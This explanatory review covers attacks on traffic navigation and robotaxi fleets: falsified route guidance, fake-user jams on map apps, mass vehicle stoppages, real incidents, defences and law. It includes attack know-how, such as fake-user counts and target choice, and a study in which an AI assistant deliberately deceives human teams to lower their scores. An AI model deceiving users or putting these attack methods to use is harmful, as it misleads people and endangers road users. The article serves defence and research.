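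The second result assumes that a fleet of automated vehicles loses trust much as people do. Ka and Ukkusuri define trust for these vehicles as a combination of how much passengers accept the routing system and how reliable the connection to it seems. But passengers who are reading or asleep may not notice a slow route. Even if they do, the vehicle will keep following the guidance unless they or the operator can switch it to another source.

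Passengers who lose trust might stop using driverless taxis, but that would not change the route of a vehicle already on the road. If a fleet takes all its routes from one navigation service, the results that assume fixed trust probably apply better until the operator intervenes.

Ka and Ukkusuri expect automated vehicles to lose trust faster than the other groups. The difference should be small with their default settings, because an inaccurate day counts five times as much as an accurate one in every group. Groups with equally long records of accurate guidance therefore lose trust at the same rate once the errors exceed their tolerance.

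### Low trust after traffic has recovered

When the full-strength attack ended, total travel time in Sioux Falls returned to normal immediately, but trust took about 77 days to recover to 95% of its earlier level. Ka and Ukkusuri call this period a hidden vulnerability window. A road authority that looked only at travel times would conclude that the problem was over, even though many drivers were still discounting accurate warnings.

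The 77 days measure lost trust rather than extra delay. Demand in the model is the same every day and no road closes unexpectedly, so drivers can do well by relying on experience. Real drivers need guidance most on unusual days, such as when a crash blocks a motorway. The model therefore leaves out the main harm of distrust, which is that drivers ignore correct guidance on those days, and it makes distrust look like a better protection against false guidance than it is.

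Drivers who lose trust faster are delayed less during an attack, but their trust takes longer to recover. Ka and Ukkusuri varied how much more an inaccurate day affects trust than an accurate one, at an attack intensity of 0.7. When the two counted equally, the attack added 7.8% to total travel time and trust recovered in 38 days. When an inaccurate day counted 15 times as much, the attack added 1.2%, but recovery took 88 days.

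### Learned attackers and drivers who lose trust

Ka and Ukkusuri's attacker follows a fixed rule. It falsifies routes through the same ten edges at the same intensity every day, even long after drivers have stopped believing the guidance. A learned attacker would probably learn that smaller errors do more damage in the long run, and it might also learn to give accurate guidance for a while to rebuild trust.

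Theory and simulations from other fields also suggest that deceiving people more often is not always more effective. *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (2020) notes that a deceptive sender who deals with the same person repeatedly may benefit from telling the truth to gain trust. *Position* (2025), a study of people who rely on AI advice, found in simulations that more frequent attacks are not necessarily more effective.

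*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Secure Connected and Autonomous Traffic Modeling*, a 2025 dissertation by Ka, describes an attack algorithm that adjusts route suggestions in real time but keeps them within what drivers will accept. In traffic simulations, it caused more disruption than attacks designed for drivers who always obey, presumably because drivers rejected fewer of its suggestions. In further simulations, differences between drivers reduced congestion under moderate attacks but gave little protection against extreme ones. The algorithm optimises its suggestions rather than learning by trial and error, and the tolerance it exploits is different from trust that changes from day to day.

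The closest test with real people is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 teams of three answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. After ten rounds of ordinary help, the assistant began choosing whether to give correct or incorrect answers, with the aim of lowering the team's score, using a model of how the team's trust would change. The attack harmed the teams with both of the trust models tested, even though people gave the assistant less influence as its mistakes accumulated.

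One of the two models calculates trust from counts of successes and failures, much as Ka and Ukkusuri's does. Its predictions of how people divided their trust were less accurate than assuming that they trust everyone equally. A neural network trained on the teams' behaviour predicted it better, and the attack based on that network posed the greater risk. Trust in a quiz partner may differ from trust in an app, but the result gives reason to doubt that a simple formula captures how drivers would react.

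No one appears to have trained a reinforcement-learning attacker against drivers whose trust changes. The attacker in Eghtesad and colleagues' 2026 paper limits its false delays only to avoid the detector. Ka and Ukkusuri leave adaptive attackers for future work.

Such a test would need much longer training runs. If one simulated day takes 50 steps, a 50-day attack takes 2,500, so the same amount of computing would cover only a fiftieth as many attacks. The discount factor would also have to be much closer to 1. At 0.99 per step, a vehicle delayed ten days from now has less than 1% of the weight of one delayed today, so the attacker would gain almost nothing by preserving drivers' trust. The simulated drivers would also need to respond more gradually to errors. Otherwise the attacker could learn to keep errors just below the six-minute tolerance, a sharp limit that real drivers may not have.

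## Field demonstrations and real disruptions

Researchers have shown that live map services can display traffic jams that do not exist. Nobody has shown that false travel times slowed traffic in a real city, and testing this on a real city would be unethical. Real vehicles have jammed streets, for example when driverless taxis stopped in traffic or someone sent many cars to one place. No publicly known attack on road traffic appears to have used a learned policy.

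### False jams on Waze and Google Maps

The navigation app Waze estimates traffic from the locations its users report. In 2014, when Waze had more than 50 million users, a team at the Technion in Israel controlled a group of fake drivers, which security researchers call Sybil identities. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues describe in *Exploiting Social Navigation* how these drivers made Waze display a jam with an average speed of 8 km/h on a clear road. The attack changed Waze's recommended route from one of 1.5 km that took three minutes to one of 1.6 km that took four. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the fake drivers had stopped.

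This result confirms the attack models' assumptions that false reports can change an edge's observed travel time and that the change can alter the recommended route. It provides little evidence about delay, since a driver who followed the new route would have lost about a minute. The team worked on a closed campus to avoid misleading real users, so there were probably few genuine reports to contradict the fake ones. Fake obstacles appeared on other users' maps, but Waze did not route anyone around them.

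Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported in 2016 that a single simulated device could create false congestion on Waze and change other users' routes. Waze announced new safeguards in response.

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart of 99 phones being pulled through Berlin while Google Maps showed the streets around it as congested. Google replied that its maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in some countries, but could not yet distinguish cars from handcarts. Two years later, researchers at KTH, a university in Stockholm, misled Google Maps without any devices in the area.

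In a later KTH study, *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) write that, to their knowledge, commercial services had still not adopted any method to prevent or detect such attacks. This is an outside view, and map companies have good reasons not to publish their defences. A demonstration from 2014 or 2022 also does not show that the same attack would work today.

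### What a 20% increase in travel time means

Söderhäll and colleagues simulated how false congestion would affect drivers. They modelled a day of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of which used a navigation app. The app averaged the speeds its users had reported over the previous five minutes and recommended the fastest route. The attacker added fake users who appeared to drive very slowly along one to three target roads. The team simulated 54 attacks, combining six sets of target roads with three durations (20, 40 and 60 minutes) and three times of day.

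According to the paper's abstract, fake users who made up 3% of the app's users raised average travel time by 20%. Both figures are correct but easy to misread.

The 20% increase applies only to drivers who avoided a target road because of the attack, and only to the part of the trip where their route changed. If that part normally takes 5 minutes of a 20-minute trip, the driver loses one minute, or 5% of the whole trip. Drivers who still used the target roads showed no clear change. The calculation leaves out everyone else in the city, some of whom may have lost time when the diverted cars arrived on their roads, so it does not estimate the increase in total travel time.

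The number of diverted drivers was also small. In one hour-long evening attack, the most app users any road lost was 302, and the most any road gained was 110. If each of the 302 had lost two minutes, the total delay would have been about 10 vehicle-hours.

The 3% is an average over the whole city. On the target roads, fake users made up 76% of app users, and this local share determines what the app displays. If genuine users drive at 50 km/h and fake ones appear to move at 4 km/h, the average with 76% fake users is about 15 km/h, so the road seems to take more than three times as long as it really does. With only 3% fake users on that road, the average would be 48.6 km/h and hardly anyone would change route.

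Genuine users protect a road by reporting its true speed. In tests with one victim vehicle, a single fake user could change the vehicle's route if no genuine user was on the target road, while roads with genuine users required 4 to 12 fake users. But this protection weakens during an attack, because drivers who avoid the road no longer report its speed. Söderhäll and colleagues point out that an attacker could then keep up the false jam with fewer fake users.

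Diverting drivers did not always delay them much. In the morning rush hour, the attacks diverted most of the affected drivers but generally lengthened their trips less than attacks later in the day did. Some diverted drivers lost less time to congestion than before because they could drive close to the ideal speed on their detour. The attacks lengthened trips most consistently when they targeted several parallel main routes at once, which left fewer good alternatives.

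The team ranked roads by betweenness and then picked targets from the ranking by looking at the map, without using a learned policy. A learned attacker might do more damage in this simulator, but a real service should be harder to mislead than the simulated app, which has no historical traffic data and no check for false reports.

### Disabled vehicles as obstacles

An attacker who could stop vehicles in the road would not need to mislead drivers to disrupt traffic. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated traffic when many connected vehicles stop at once and the others have to drive around them. They did not study how someone might disable the vehicles.

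On a simulated three-lane road, traffic almost always either kept moving at about 400 vehicles per hour per lane or stopped completely. About 85% of the runs ended in a complete stop, but the runs ranged from no disabled vehicles to all vehicles disabled, so that percentage is not a forecast.

The sharp divide comes from geometry. If disabled vehicles are far enough apart, others can weave between them. If two stand nearly side by side on a two-lane road, nothing gets through, however light the traffic. Physicists call the formation of such a continuous barrier percolation. For two lanes, the formula of Vivek and colleagues is

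chance of a blocked road = 1 − [1 − (s/L) × (2 − s/L)]^((L × ρ)²)

Here L is the length of the road, ρ is the number of disabled vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and s is 14 metres, the gap a car needs to change lanes between two stopped vehicles. Each lane contains L × ρ disabled vehicles, so there are (L × ρ)² ways to pair one from each lane. The chance that a given pair is less than 14 metres apart is (s/L) × (2 − s/L). The road stays open only if no pair is that close.

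The following table applies the formula, and its version for three lanes, to a road one kilometre long.

| Disabled vehicles per km in each lane | Chance of a block, two lanes | Chance of a block, three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

Six vehicles per kilometre is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the density, doubling the density from three to six nearly triples the risk on two lanes. A third lane lowers the risk a lot, because it then takes three vehicles in a row to block the road. The formula closely matched both the simulations and a test in which Vivek and colleagues "disabled" random vehicles in recordings of real American traffic.

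They then used the formula to block streets at random in a map of Manhattan. At about 13 disabled vehicles per kilometre per lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and at about 20 almost every road was blocked. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled vehicles in total, more than 95% of the streets stayed open. In one run, however, 2,500 vehicles blocked over 70% of the roads in a single neighbourhood.

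The model assumes that all the vehicles stop at once in random places and that nobody moves them, so it describes the first minutes after a mass failure better than the following hours. It also leaves out delays on partly blocked roads. These delays can make traffic very slow even at densities of stopped vehicles well below those that split a city into disconnected parts, as has since happened with robotaxis (driverless taxis).

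### Robotaxi fleets that stalled by accident

The table lists the main recent events in which vehicles jammed streets together or someone tampered with street equipment.

| Event | Kind | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, September 2022: fake taxi orders | Attack | Several dozen taxis, or hundreds | Under one hour, or over two |
| Three Californian cities, April 2025: altered crosswalk audio | Prank | Crossings in three cities | No traffic delay reported |
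| San Francisco, July 2025: mass robotaxi order | Prank | 50 people | Local service off until next morning |
| San Francisco, December 2025: power cut | Accident | 1,593 robotaxi stoppages | Service off until next afternoon |
| Wuhan, March 2026: system failure | Accident | About 80 to 100 robotaxis | Up to two hours for one passenger |
| San Francisco, July 2026: holiday gridlock | Accident | Dozens of robotaxis | Hours |

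The best-documented case began on 20 December 2025 with a fire at a substation in San Francisco. The fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis then began to stop at junctions and in traffic lanes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. The vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many vehicles asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, and that just over 800 of its vehicles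 entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo vehicles stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stoppages with vehicles. About 800 vehicles were in the area, so each stopped about twice on average.

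SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve stopped vehicles manually in at least 63 cases, and that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. (Mission Local, 2025) and resumed it the following afternoon.

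Nobody has published how much the robotaxis added to the delay caused by the power cut. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark signals, and at a public hearing its representatives declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. The model of Vivek and colleagues spreads disabled vehicles evenly along the roads, whereas many of these robotaxis stopped at junctions, where one vehicle can obstruct several edges. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular vehicles first.

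Waymo has since added a way to alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so vehicles no longer need to request help at every dark signal. But the vehicles still had trouble when police directed traffic by hand, as often happens when signals fail. In November 2026, the company issued a recall over how its vehicles handle manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

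On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service failed and stopped on main and elevated roads in Wuhan, China. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news column, puts the number at 80 to 100, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. The column describes severe congestion, several rear-end crashes and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

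According to the column, the vehicles stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers. Police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. By early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Nothing in these accounts points to an attack. The service stayed off the roads for about four months and returned in August, but only in some outer districts.

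A hundred vehicles are very few for a city the size of Wuhan, and far fewer than the thousands it took to break up the street network in the Manhattan model. They still caused severe congestion, probably because they stopped on fast main roads, where drivers did not expect an obstacle and had few ways around it.

Robotaxis can also prolong an ordinary traffic jam. Dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some lost power and needed towing. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. The congestion disabled the vehicles, which then made it worse. None of the attack simulations discussed so far includes this effect.

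### Vehicles sent to one place on purpose

The clearest real attack happened in Moscow on 1 September 2022. Someone used fake orders to send drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, to the same part of the city. The hacktivist group Anonymous claimed responsibility, as Holroyd reported in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* (2022).

Accounts of the damage differ widely. Holroyd writes of hundreds of drivers and cites a Forbes report that the jam lasted more than two hours. Yandex mentioned several dozen drivers in a statement quoted by Newsweek. The company also said the congestion lasted less than an hour, according to VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time*. Yandex had an interest in making the attack look small, while videos on social media tend to show the worst spot, so the actual figures may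 fall between the two accounts. No one seems to have published measurements of the delay to other traffic. Yandex said it had improved its detection of such orders and would compensate drivers who were stuck for at least 40 minutes.

This attack resembles the fake trip requests that Yang and colleagues modelled, except that real cars set out in response. It also avoided the main uncertainty about false route guidance, which is whether drivers will follow it. Drivers can freely ignore a suggested detour, but taxi drivers had a reason to respond to the orders because they would otherwise lose fares.

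A driverless taxi is even more likely to go where it is ordered to go. In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. None of them took the rides, and each paid a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025). Waymo stopped offering rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025). It did not resume them there until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026).

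Fifty robotaxis would fill about 350 metres of a single lane at seven metres per car, the spacing Vivek and colleagues use for dense traffic. On a dead-end street, such a queue mostly inconveniences the residents and the company. The same queue on a main road would do more harm, but the prank does not show how much. All the participants placed genuine orders from genuine accounts, so a check for fake users would not have stopped them.

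Recent tampering with street equipment has been milder. In April 2025, someone replaced the spoken instructions at crosswalks in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City with imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Hernandez reports in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* that the state transport department had never changed the manufacturer's passwords. According to Mountain View Voice, all three cities' systems went silent while the operators dealt with the problem. The prank affected people who rely on the audio to cross safely, but there is no report that it changed the lights or delayed traffic. It is evidence of poor security in roadside devices rather than of the signal attacks researchers have simulated.

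### The Fort Lee lane closures

Officials caused the best-known case of deliberate congestion without hacking or false data, by reassigning toll lanes at the George Washington Bridge, which connects Fort Lee, New Jersey, to New York. Three of the lanes had long served Fort Lee's morning traffic. In September 2013, officials allied with the state's governor, Chris Christie, cut them to one because the town's mayor had refused to support Christie's re-election. They gave the other two lanes to drivers on the main highway and described the change as a traffic study.

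The closures lasted four days. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), traffic in Fort Lee came to a halt, school buses stood still for hours and an ambulance struggled to reach a heart attack victim. In the attack models' terms, the officials reduced the real capacity of one edge. If three lanes had been just enough for the morning traffic, then with one lane the queue would have grown by two cars for every three that arrived.

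The bridge's operator recorded traffic during the closures, which makes this case more informative than the one in Moscow. Its data showed that drivers on the main highway saved some time, but drivers from Fort Lee lost considerably more. The increase in total travel time therefore understates the town's losses, because the highway drivers' savings offset part of them. An attacker trained to maximise total travel time might even have chosen a different edge, where no drivers saved time.

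The officials in Fort Lee, the hackers in Moscow and the group in San Francisco each picked one place and overloaded it. They did not need to search thousands of edges for the worst combination or react to traffic minute by minute, the two tasks a learned policy is meant to do better than a person.

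## What road authorities, map services and fleet operators can do

The taxi jam in Moscow and the simulations of Cologne suggest that an attacker's access matters more than their skill. Operators can therefore start by asking the following questions about a single road segment.

| Question | Map service | Road authority | Fleet operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the data? | App users, fake accounts, staff, data suppliers | Anyone who can send queue reports or log in to roadside equipment | The map supplier, and customers who place orders |
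| Who would notice? | Genuine drivers on that road, if any use the app | Control-room staff with cameras or separate sensors | Passengers and remote assistants |
| What slows the response? | Diverted drivers stop reporting the road's true speed | Many junctions have no camera | Many vehicles ask for help at once |
| What is the fallback? | Historical travel times | A fixed-time signal plan | A second map source, or a safe place to stop off the road |

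One party often has evidence that another needs. For example, a road authority's camera may show an empty street where a private map shows a jam, but the map company does not see the camera footage. Fallbacks also need testing, since in Cologne the fallback, a fixed plan, caused longer waits than most of the attacks did.

### Proof that a reporting device is real

Software can imitate phones at almost no cost, so an attacker can create enough fake users to outnumber the real drivers on a road. Device verification is meant to make each fake user cost about as much as a real phone in a real car.

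Wang, Wang and colleagues, the Santa Barbara team that created false congestion on Waze, also designed a defence. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, they propose having phones confirm that they are near each other. When two users' cars come close, the server tells one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and the other phone has to send the code back. A phone simulated on a distant computer cannot receive the code. In tests on a highway, the exchange worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

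Over months, these meetings form a proximity graph, in which nodes are devices and edges connect devices that have met. The server starts from a few trusted nodes, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known hotels, and calculates where short random walks along the edges are likely to end. Fake devices connect to the other devices only through the attacker's real phones, so few walks reach them and they get low trust scores.

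The team simulated 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 fake ones. When the attacker had one real phone, a randomly chosen fake user scored lower than a randomly chosen genuine user more than 98% of the time, even after that phone had recorded 50,000 meetings. An attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance.

Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues object in *Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks* that an attacker who drives a real car has genuine links to other cars, so the fakes do not form a separate cluster. But the ranking still worked in the simulation with one real phone, which is roughly this case.

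The proximity graph is much less effective against small groups of fake users than against large ones. With 20 fakes, the figure fell to 90%, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 genuine users looked more suspicious than the average fake. To block that fake, the service would also have to block those genuine users. Yet in the Ingolstadt simulations, 4 to 12 fake users could change a vehicle's route even on a road with genuine users.

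The tests simulated meetings using a mathematical model of how people encounter each other, because the team had no suitable records of real trips. A real service would also have to store who had been near whom, which many users might consider worse than an occasional false report of a jam. A presence check also cannot tell whether a phone is in a car, so it would not have exposed the 99 phones in the Berlin handcart, which were real and present.

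Eryonucu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, check devices when they register. Phones in a small area take turns to broadcast over Bluetooth and to listen. An attacker's phone may broadcast under many names, but its position gives it away. Received strength falls with distance, roughly as

strength = constant × transmitted power / distance^α

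where α depends on the surroundings. Suppose α is 2, one listener is 10 metres from the phone and another is 20 metres away. The first listener receives a signal four times as strong, whatever the transmitted power. Every fake identity on that phone produces the same ratio of four, while a genuine phone elsewhere usually produces a different one. The server penalises identities whose ratios match. Fake listeners can lie to frame genuine users, so the server also discards the evidence of anyone it evicts and recalculates the penalties.

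In simulations of a circle 70 metres across, this method removed all the fakes even when they made up 45% of the participants. Users give up little privacy, because they reveal only their rough area and take a new pseudonym for each session. However, the method penalises missing signals, so a faulty Bluetooth radio could get an honest user evicted.

The method also needs a crowd. If the server started with only ten users, an attacker could register five to seven fakes and outnumber the rest. A crowd is hardest to find on quiet roads, where one fake user can be enough to change a route. The method is also difficult to use with moving cars, since a car at 50 km/h crosses the whole circle in five seconds. It seems better suited to people who register while parked or on foot.

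### Physical limits and roadside sensors

An operator can also reject reports that describe impossible traffic. If at most 1,800 vehicles per hour can arrive in a lane, no more than five can join its queue in ten seconds. The stronger attacker in Cologne could add 20 false vehicles per lane to a single report. With a limit on queue growth, that attacker would need 40 seconds to build up the same false queue. This would only delay the attack. To stop it, the controller would also need a sensor further up the road to show that no vehicles had arrived.

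Limiting how fast reported travel times can change has a greater drawback, because a crash can close a road in seconds. If a service let the reported time rise by at most one minute per minute, it would take 15 minutes to show a 15-minute delay, and drivers would keep joining the queue in the meantime.

Limits on how fast travel times can fall are easier to justify. If 300 vehicles are waiting and 1,800 per hour can leave, the queue takes ten minutes to clear, so a report that the road emptied sooner must be wrong. Such limits may also be more useful, since falsely short times did far more damage than falsely long ones in the San Francisco simulations.

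An attacker who knows the limits used to check whether data is plausible can keep false data within them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, calculate small changes to training data that steer a transport model towards a result the attacker has chosen, even when the model has to respect physical constraints. They assume the attacker knows the data and the model completely, and their example is a program that detects lane changes, so the result is only weak evidence about delay on a road network. It does suggest that operators should use plausibility limits to restrict how far an attacker can falsify data, but not rely on them to detect false data.

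Roadside sensors provide evidence that an attacker cannot fake with phones. Many are old, imprecise and far apart, but Shoukry and colleagues show that even poor sensors can help decide which vehicles' reports to trust. Cars in their model report their own speed and the speeds of cars around them. Their program finds every group of cars whose reports agree, compares each group's average speed with an estimate from the sensors, and accepts the reports of the group whose average is closest.

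Suppose the sensors indicate a speed of 80 km/h, while one group reports an average of 95 km/h and another reports 12 km/h. The program selects the first group and displays 95 km/h, because it uses the sensors only to choose between the groups. The displayed speed can therefore be more accurate than the sensors.

Shoukry and colleagues tested this in a simulation of Bologna's morning rush hour with more than 22,000 vehicles. When 80% of the reported cars were fake, an unprotected routing system treated the main road as jammed and sent all the vehicles in the test down side roads. Their average travel time rose to almost an hour, whereas with the defence it mostly stayed at a few minutes.

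The proof behind the defence holds only if the sensors' errors average out to zero. They may not after a crash between two sensors. The readings would still indicate free-flowing traffic, and the program might reject honest drivers who report a jam. The attacker must also have no access to the sensor data.

The method needs cars that can measure their neighbours' speeds, which a phone on a dashboard cannot do. It also takes a lot of computation because it must consider whether each car is honest and whether it is real, which gives about a million combinations for ten cars. A faster version uses one yes-or-no variable per car, which gives 1,024 combinations for ten cars, but it performed worse in the heavy attack. Adding a few trusted vehicles, such as police cars with tamper-proof equipment, reduced the number of groups to compare, mainly in the faster version.

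### Limits on rerouting

The Bologna attack did so much damage partly because the routing system sent every vehicle in the test the same way. A service that limits how many vehicles it diverts at once can reduce the damage without having to detect false data.

In the earlier example of two identical roads, 1,000 drivers split evenly and total travel time is 20,000 minutes. Suppose the service receives a report of a long delay on one road. Without a limit, all 500 drivers on that road switch, and everyone needs 30 minutes.

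| Drivers the service diverts | Total if the delay is false | Total if 20 minutes' delay is real | Total if 60 minutes' delay is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 30,000 min | 30,000 min | 30,000 min |
| At most 250 | 22,500 min | 27,500 min | 37,500 min |
| At most 100 | 20,400 min | 28,400 min | 44,400 min |

A limit of 100 removes 96% of the attack's damage. It also helps when a 20-minute delay is real, because without it the service overfills the other road. But if the road is almost closed, the same limit adds 14,400 minutes to the total.

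One solution is to lift the limit once someone has checked the report. The service could divert 100 drivers immediately and the rest after a person has looked at a camera or called the road authority. This works best for rare, large diversions. Checking the 526 false alarms a year from the detector in the earlier example would take about 130 hours at 15 minutes each, but a city with 100 such detectors would need around seven full-time staff.

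Checks can also pile up when they matter most, as they did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut, so a review system needs a rule for when nobody responds. For route advice, a reasonable default would be to let the limit rise gradually, so that a real closure does not trap drivers while the control room is busy.

Fleet operators can likewise cap how many taxis may head for one street. A cap would have reduced the jam in Moscow, and it would have worked on the 50 robotaxis in San Francisco even though genuine customers had ordered them. But it would also make people leaving a concert wait longer or walk a few streets to be picked up.

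### A learned attacker as a stress test

To test these defences together, an operator could train an attacker against a simulation of its own network. The simulation should first reproduce measured traffic, including on days with crashes. The operator would then give the attacker only the access a real intruder might gain, such as the reports from one data supplier. A test in which the attacker can falsify reports for every road in the city would reveal little about the harm a real intruder could do.

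The operator should train the attacker from several random seeds and compare the results with those of simple rules and a random search. If the learned attacker cannot beat these, it was probably trained badly. An operator worried about ambulances should train the attacker with a reward for delaying them.

Once the test finds a damaging attack, the operator can change the defence and train new attackers from scratch against the new defence. Rerunning the old attacker is not enough, because it learned to exploit a weakness that may no longer exist.

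A successful attack proves that the simulated defence has a weakness. The operator can then test whether the real system shares it, for example by feeding the same false reports to a copy of that system that is not connected to live traffic. An unsuccessful attack shows only that these particular attackers, with this access and this much training, found no serious weakness in this simulator. A better attacker could still find one, and so could an attacker with access that the operator failed to consider, such as a supplier's stolen password.

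For very small attacks, an operator can get a stronger result by testing every option than by training an attacker. The San Francisco model has 8,418 ordinary road segments, so a computer could test a fixed false travel time on each one and find the worst. This would establish the maximum effect of that attack in the simulator, apart from random variation between runs. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because there are about 35 million pairs of segments. A learned attacker is most useful for these larger combinations and for attacks that change as traffic reacts.

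### Which rules cover false traffic data

European law covers at least some false traffic data. The European Union's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, including road authorities responsible for traffic control and operators of intelligent transport systems. Their duties include analysing risks, planning for disruption, controlling access and considering the security of their suppliers. The directive defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that networks provide. An intruder who alters queue reports would clearly cause such an incident.

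Once an operator becomes aware of a serious incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. If nobody notices a false jam, these deadlines never start and the operator never has to report it.

The definition applies less clearly to attacks that use genuine devices. The phones in the Berlin handcart presumably sent their true positions and speeds, but Google Maps wrongly showed a traffic jam. A regulator could argue that this compromised the integrity of the service, but no one had tampered with the data.

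The directive takes effect through national law. Finland's act has applied since April 2025 to providers of traffic control and operators of intelligent transport systems, among others, according to Traficom's *Cybersecurity of road infrastructure and intelligent transport (ITS) operations*. By April 2026, 22 of the 27 member states had passed such laws, according to DEKRA's *NIS2 Cybersecurity Reform Proposed* (2026). The European Commission proposed changes to the directive in January 2026.

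A separate EU regulation on live traffic information, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.2.2022 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2022), requires navigation services to include temporary traffic measures that authorities publish in machine-readable form through a national access point. Companies and authorities must also report errors in shared data to the supplier, which must correct them in good time. Authorities may ask navigation services for traffic data on fair commercial terms, and this data could help them check one source against another.

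These rules give an authority a way to respond to a false jam, but they don't specifically require anyone to verify that reports come from real vehicles. They also leave member states to agree on minimum quality standards. A false closure published at the shared access point could reach every navigation service at once, so authorities should probably protect the access point at least as carefully as their traffic signals.

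UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks to their vehicles, and its list of threats includes fake vehicles that make a road seem busy. It concerns the messages a vehicle receives, not the accuracy of a map service's traffic data.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their virtual test tools are credible, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform (UN News, 2026). The draft rules required them to report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). That might include a robotaxi blocking a junction because of a false map, depending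 on how regulators interpret the phrase.

The global version of these rules takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, including in the United States (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). US cities run most of their own signals, and federal advice on securing them is largely voluntary. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but the order doesn't cover a robotaxi that blocks a lane without hitting anything.

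California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, requires companies, from July 2026, to give emergency services a direct line and to move driverless vehicles out of areas that officials close off. This would help in another power cut. Operators will also need to authenticate the orders to move, because a forged one could redirect a fleet.

### Who pays for the delay

None of these rules gives drivers a right to compensation when a map service sends them the wrong way. NIS2 allows countries to hold managers liable for neglecting their cybersecurity duties, but that is a matter between the company and its regulator. Under the directive, reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

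A driver or a town would have to rely on ordinary contract or negligence law, which varies between countries. They would usually have to prove that the service was careless and that this caused a real loss. Even the most damaging attack in the San Francisco simulations delayed each vehicle by only 43 seconds on average, and hardly anyone would sue over that. People on a side street that suddenly fills with traffic may lose more, but they may not use the app.

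A late ambulance would be a much stronger case, because the harm is serious and the victim is easy to identify. The company could blame the attacker as the main culprit, but researchers have demonstrated false jams since 2014, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen one. The outcome would probably depend on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, and without an agreed standard for verifying traffic reports, a court would have little to judge those precautions against.

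Even deliberate congestion can be hard to punish. The US Supreme Court overturned the federal fraud convictions in the Fort Lee case because the officials had not tried to obtain money or property.

### Whether to publish attack code

Eghtesad and colleagues released the code for both their 2024 and 2026 attackers. Others can use it to check the work and measure what the papers leave out, such as the 2026 detector's false-alarm rate. Road authorities can also use it as a starting point for their own stress tests.

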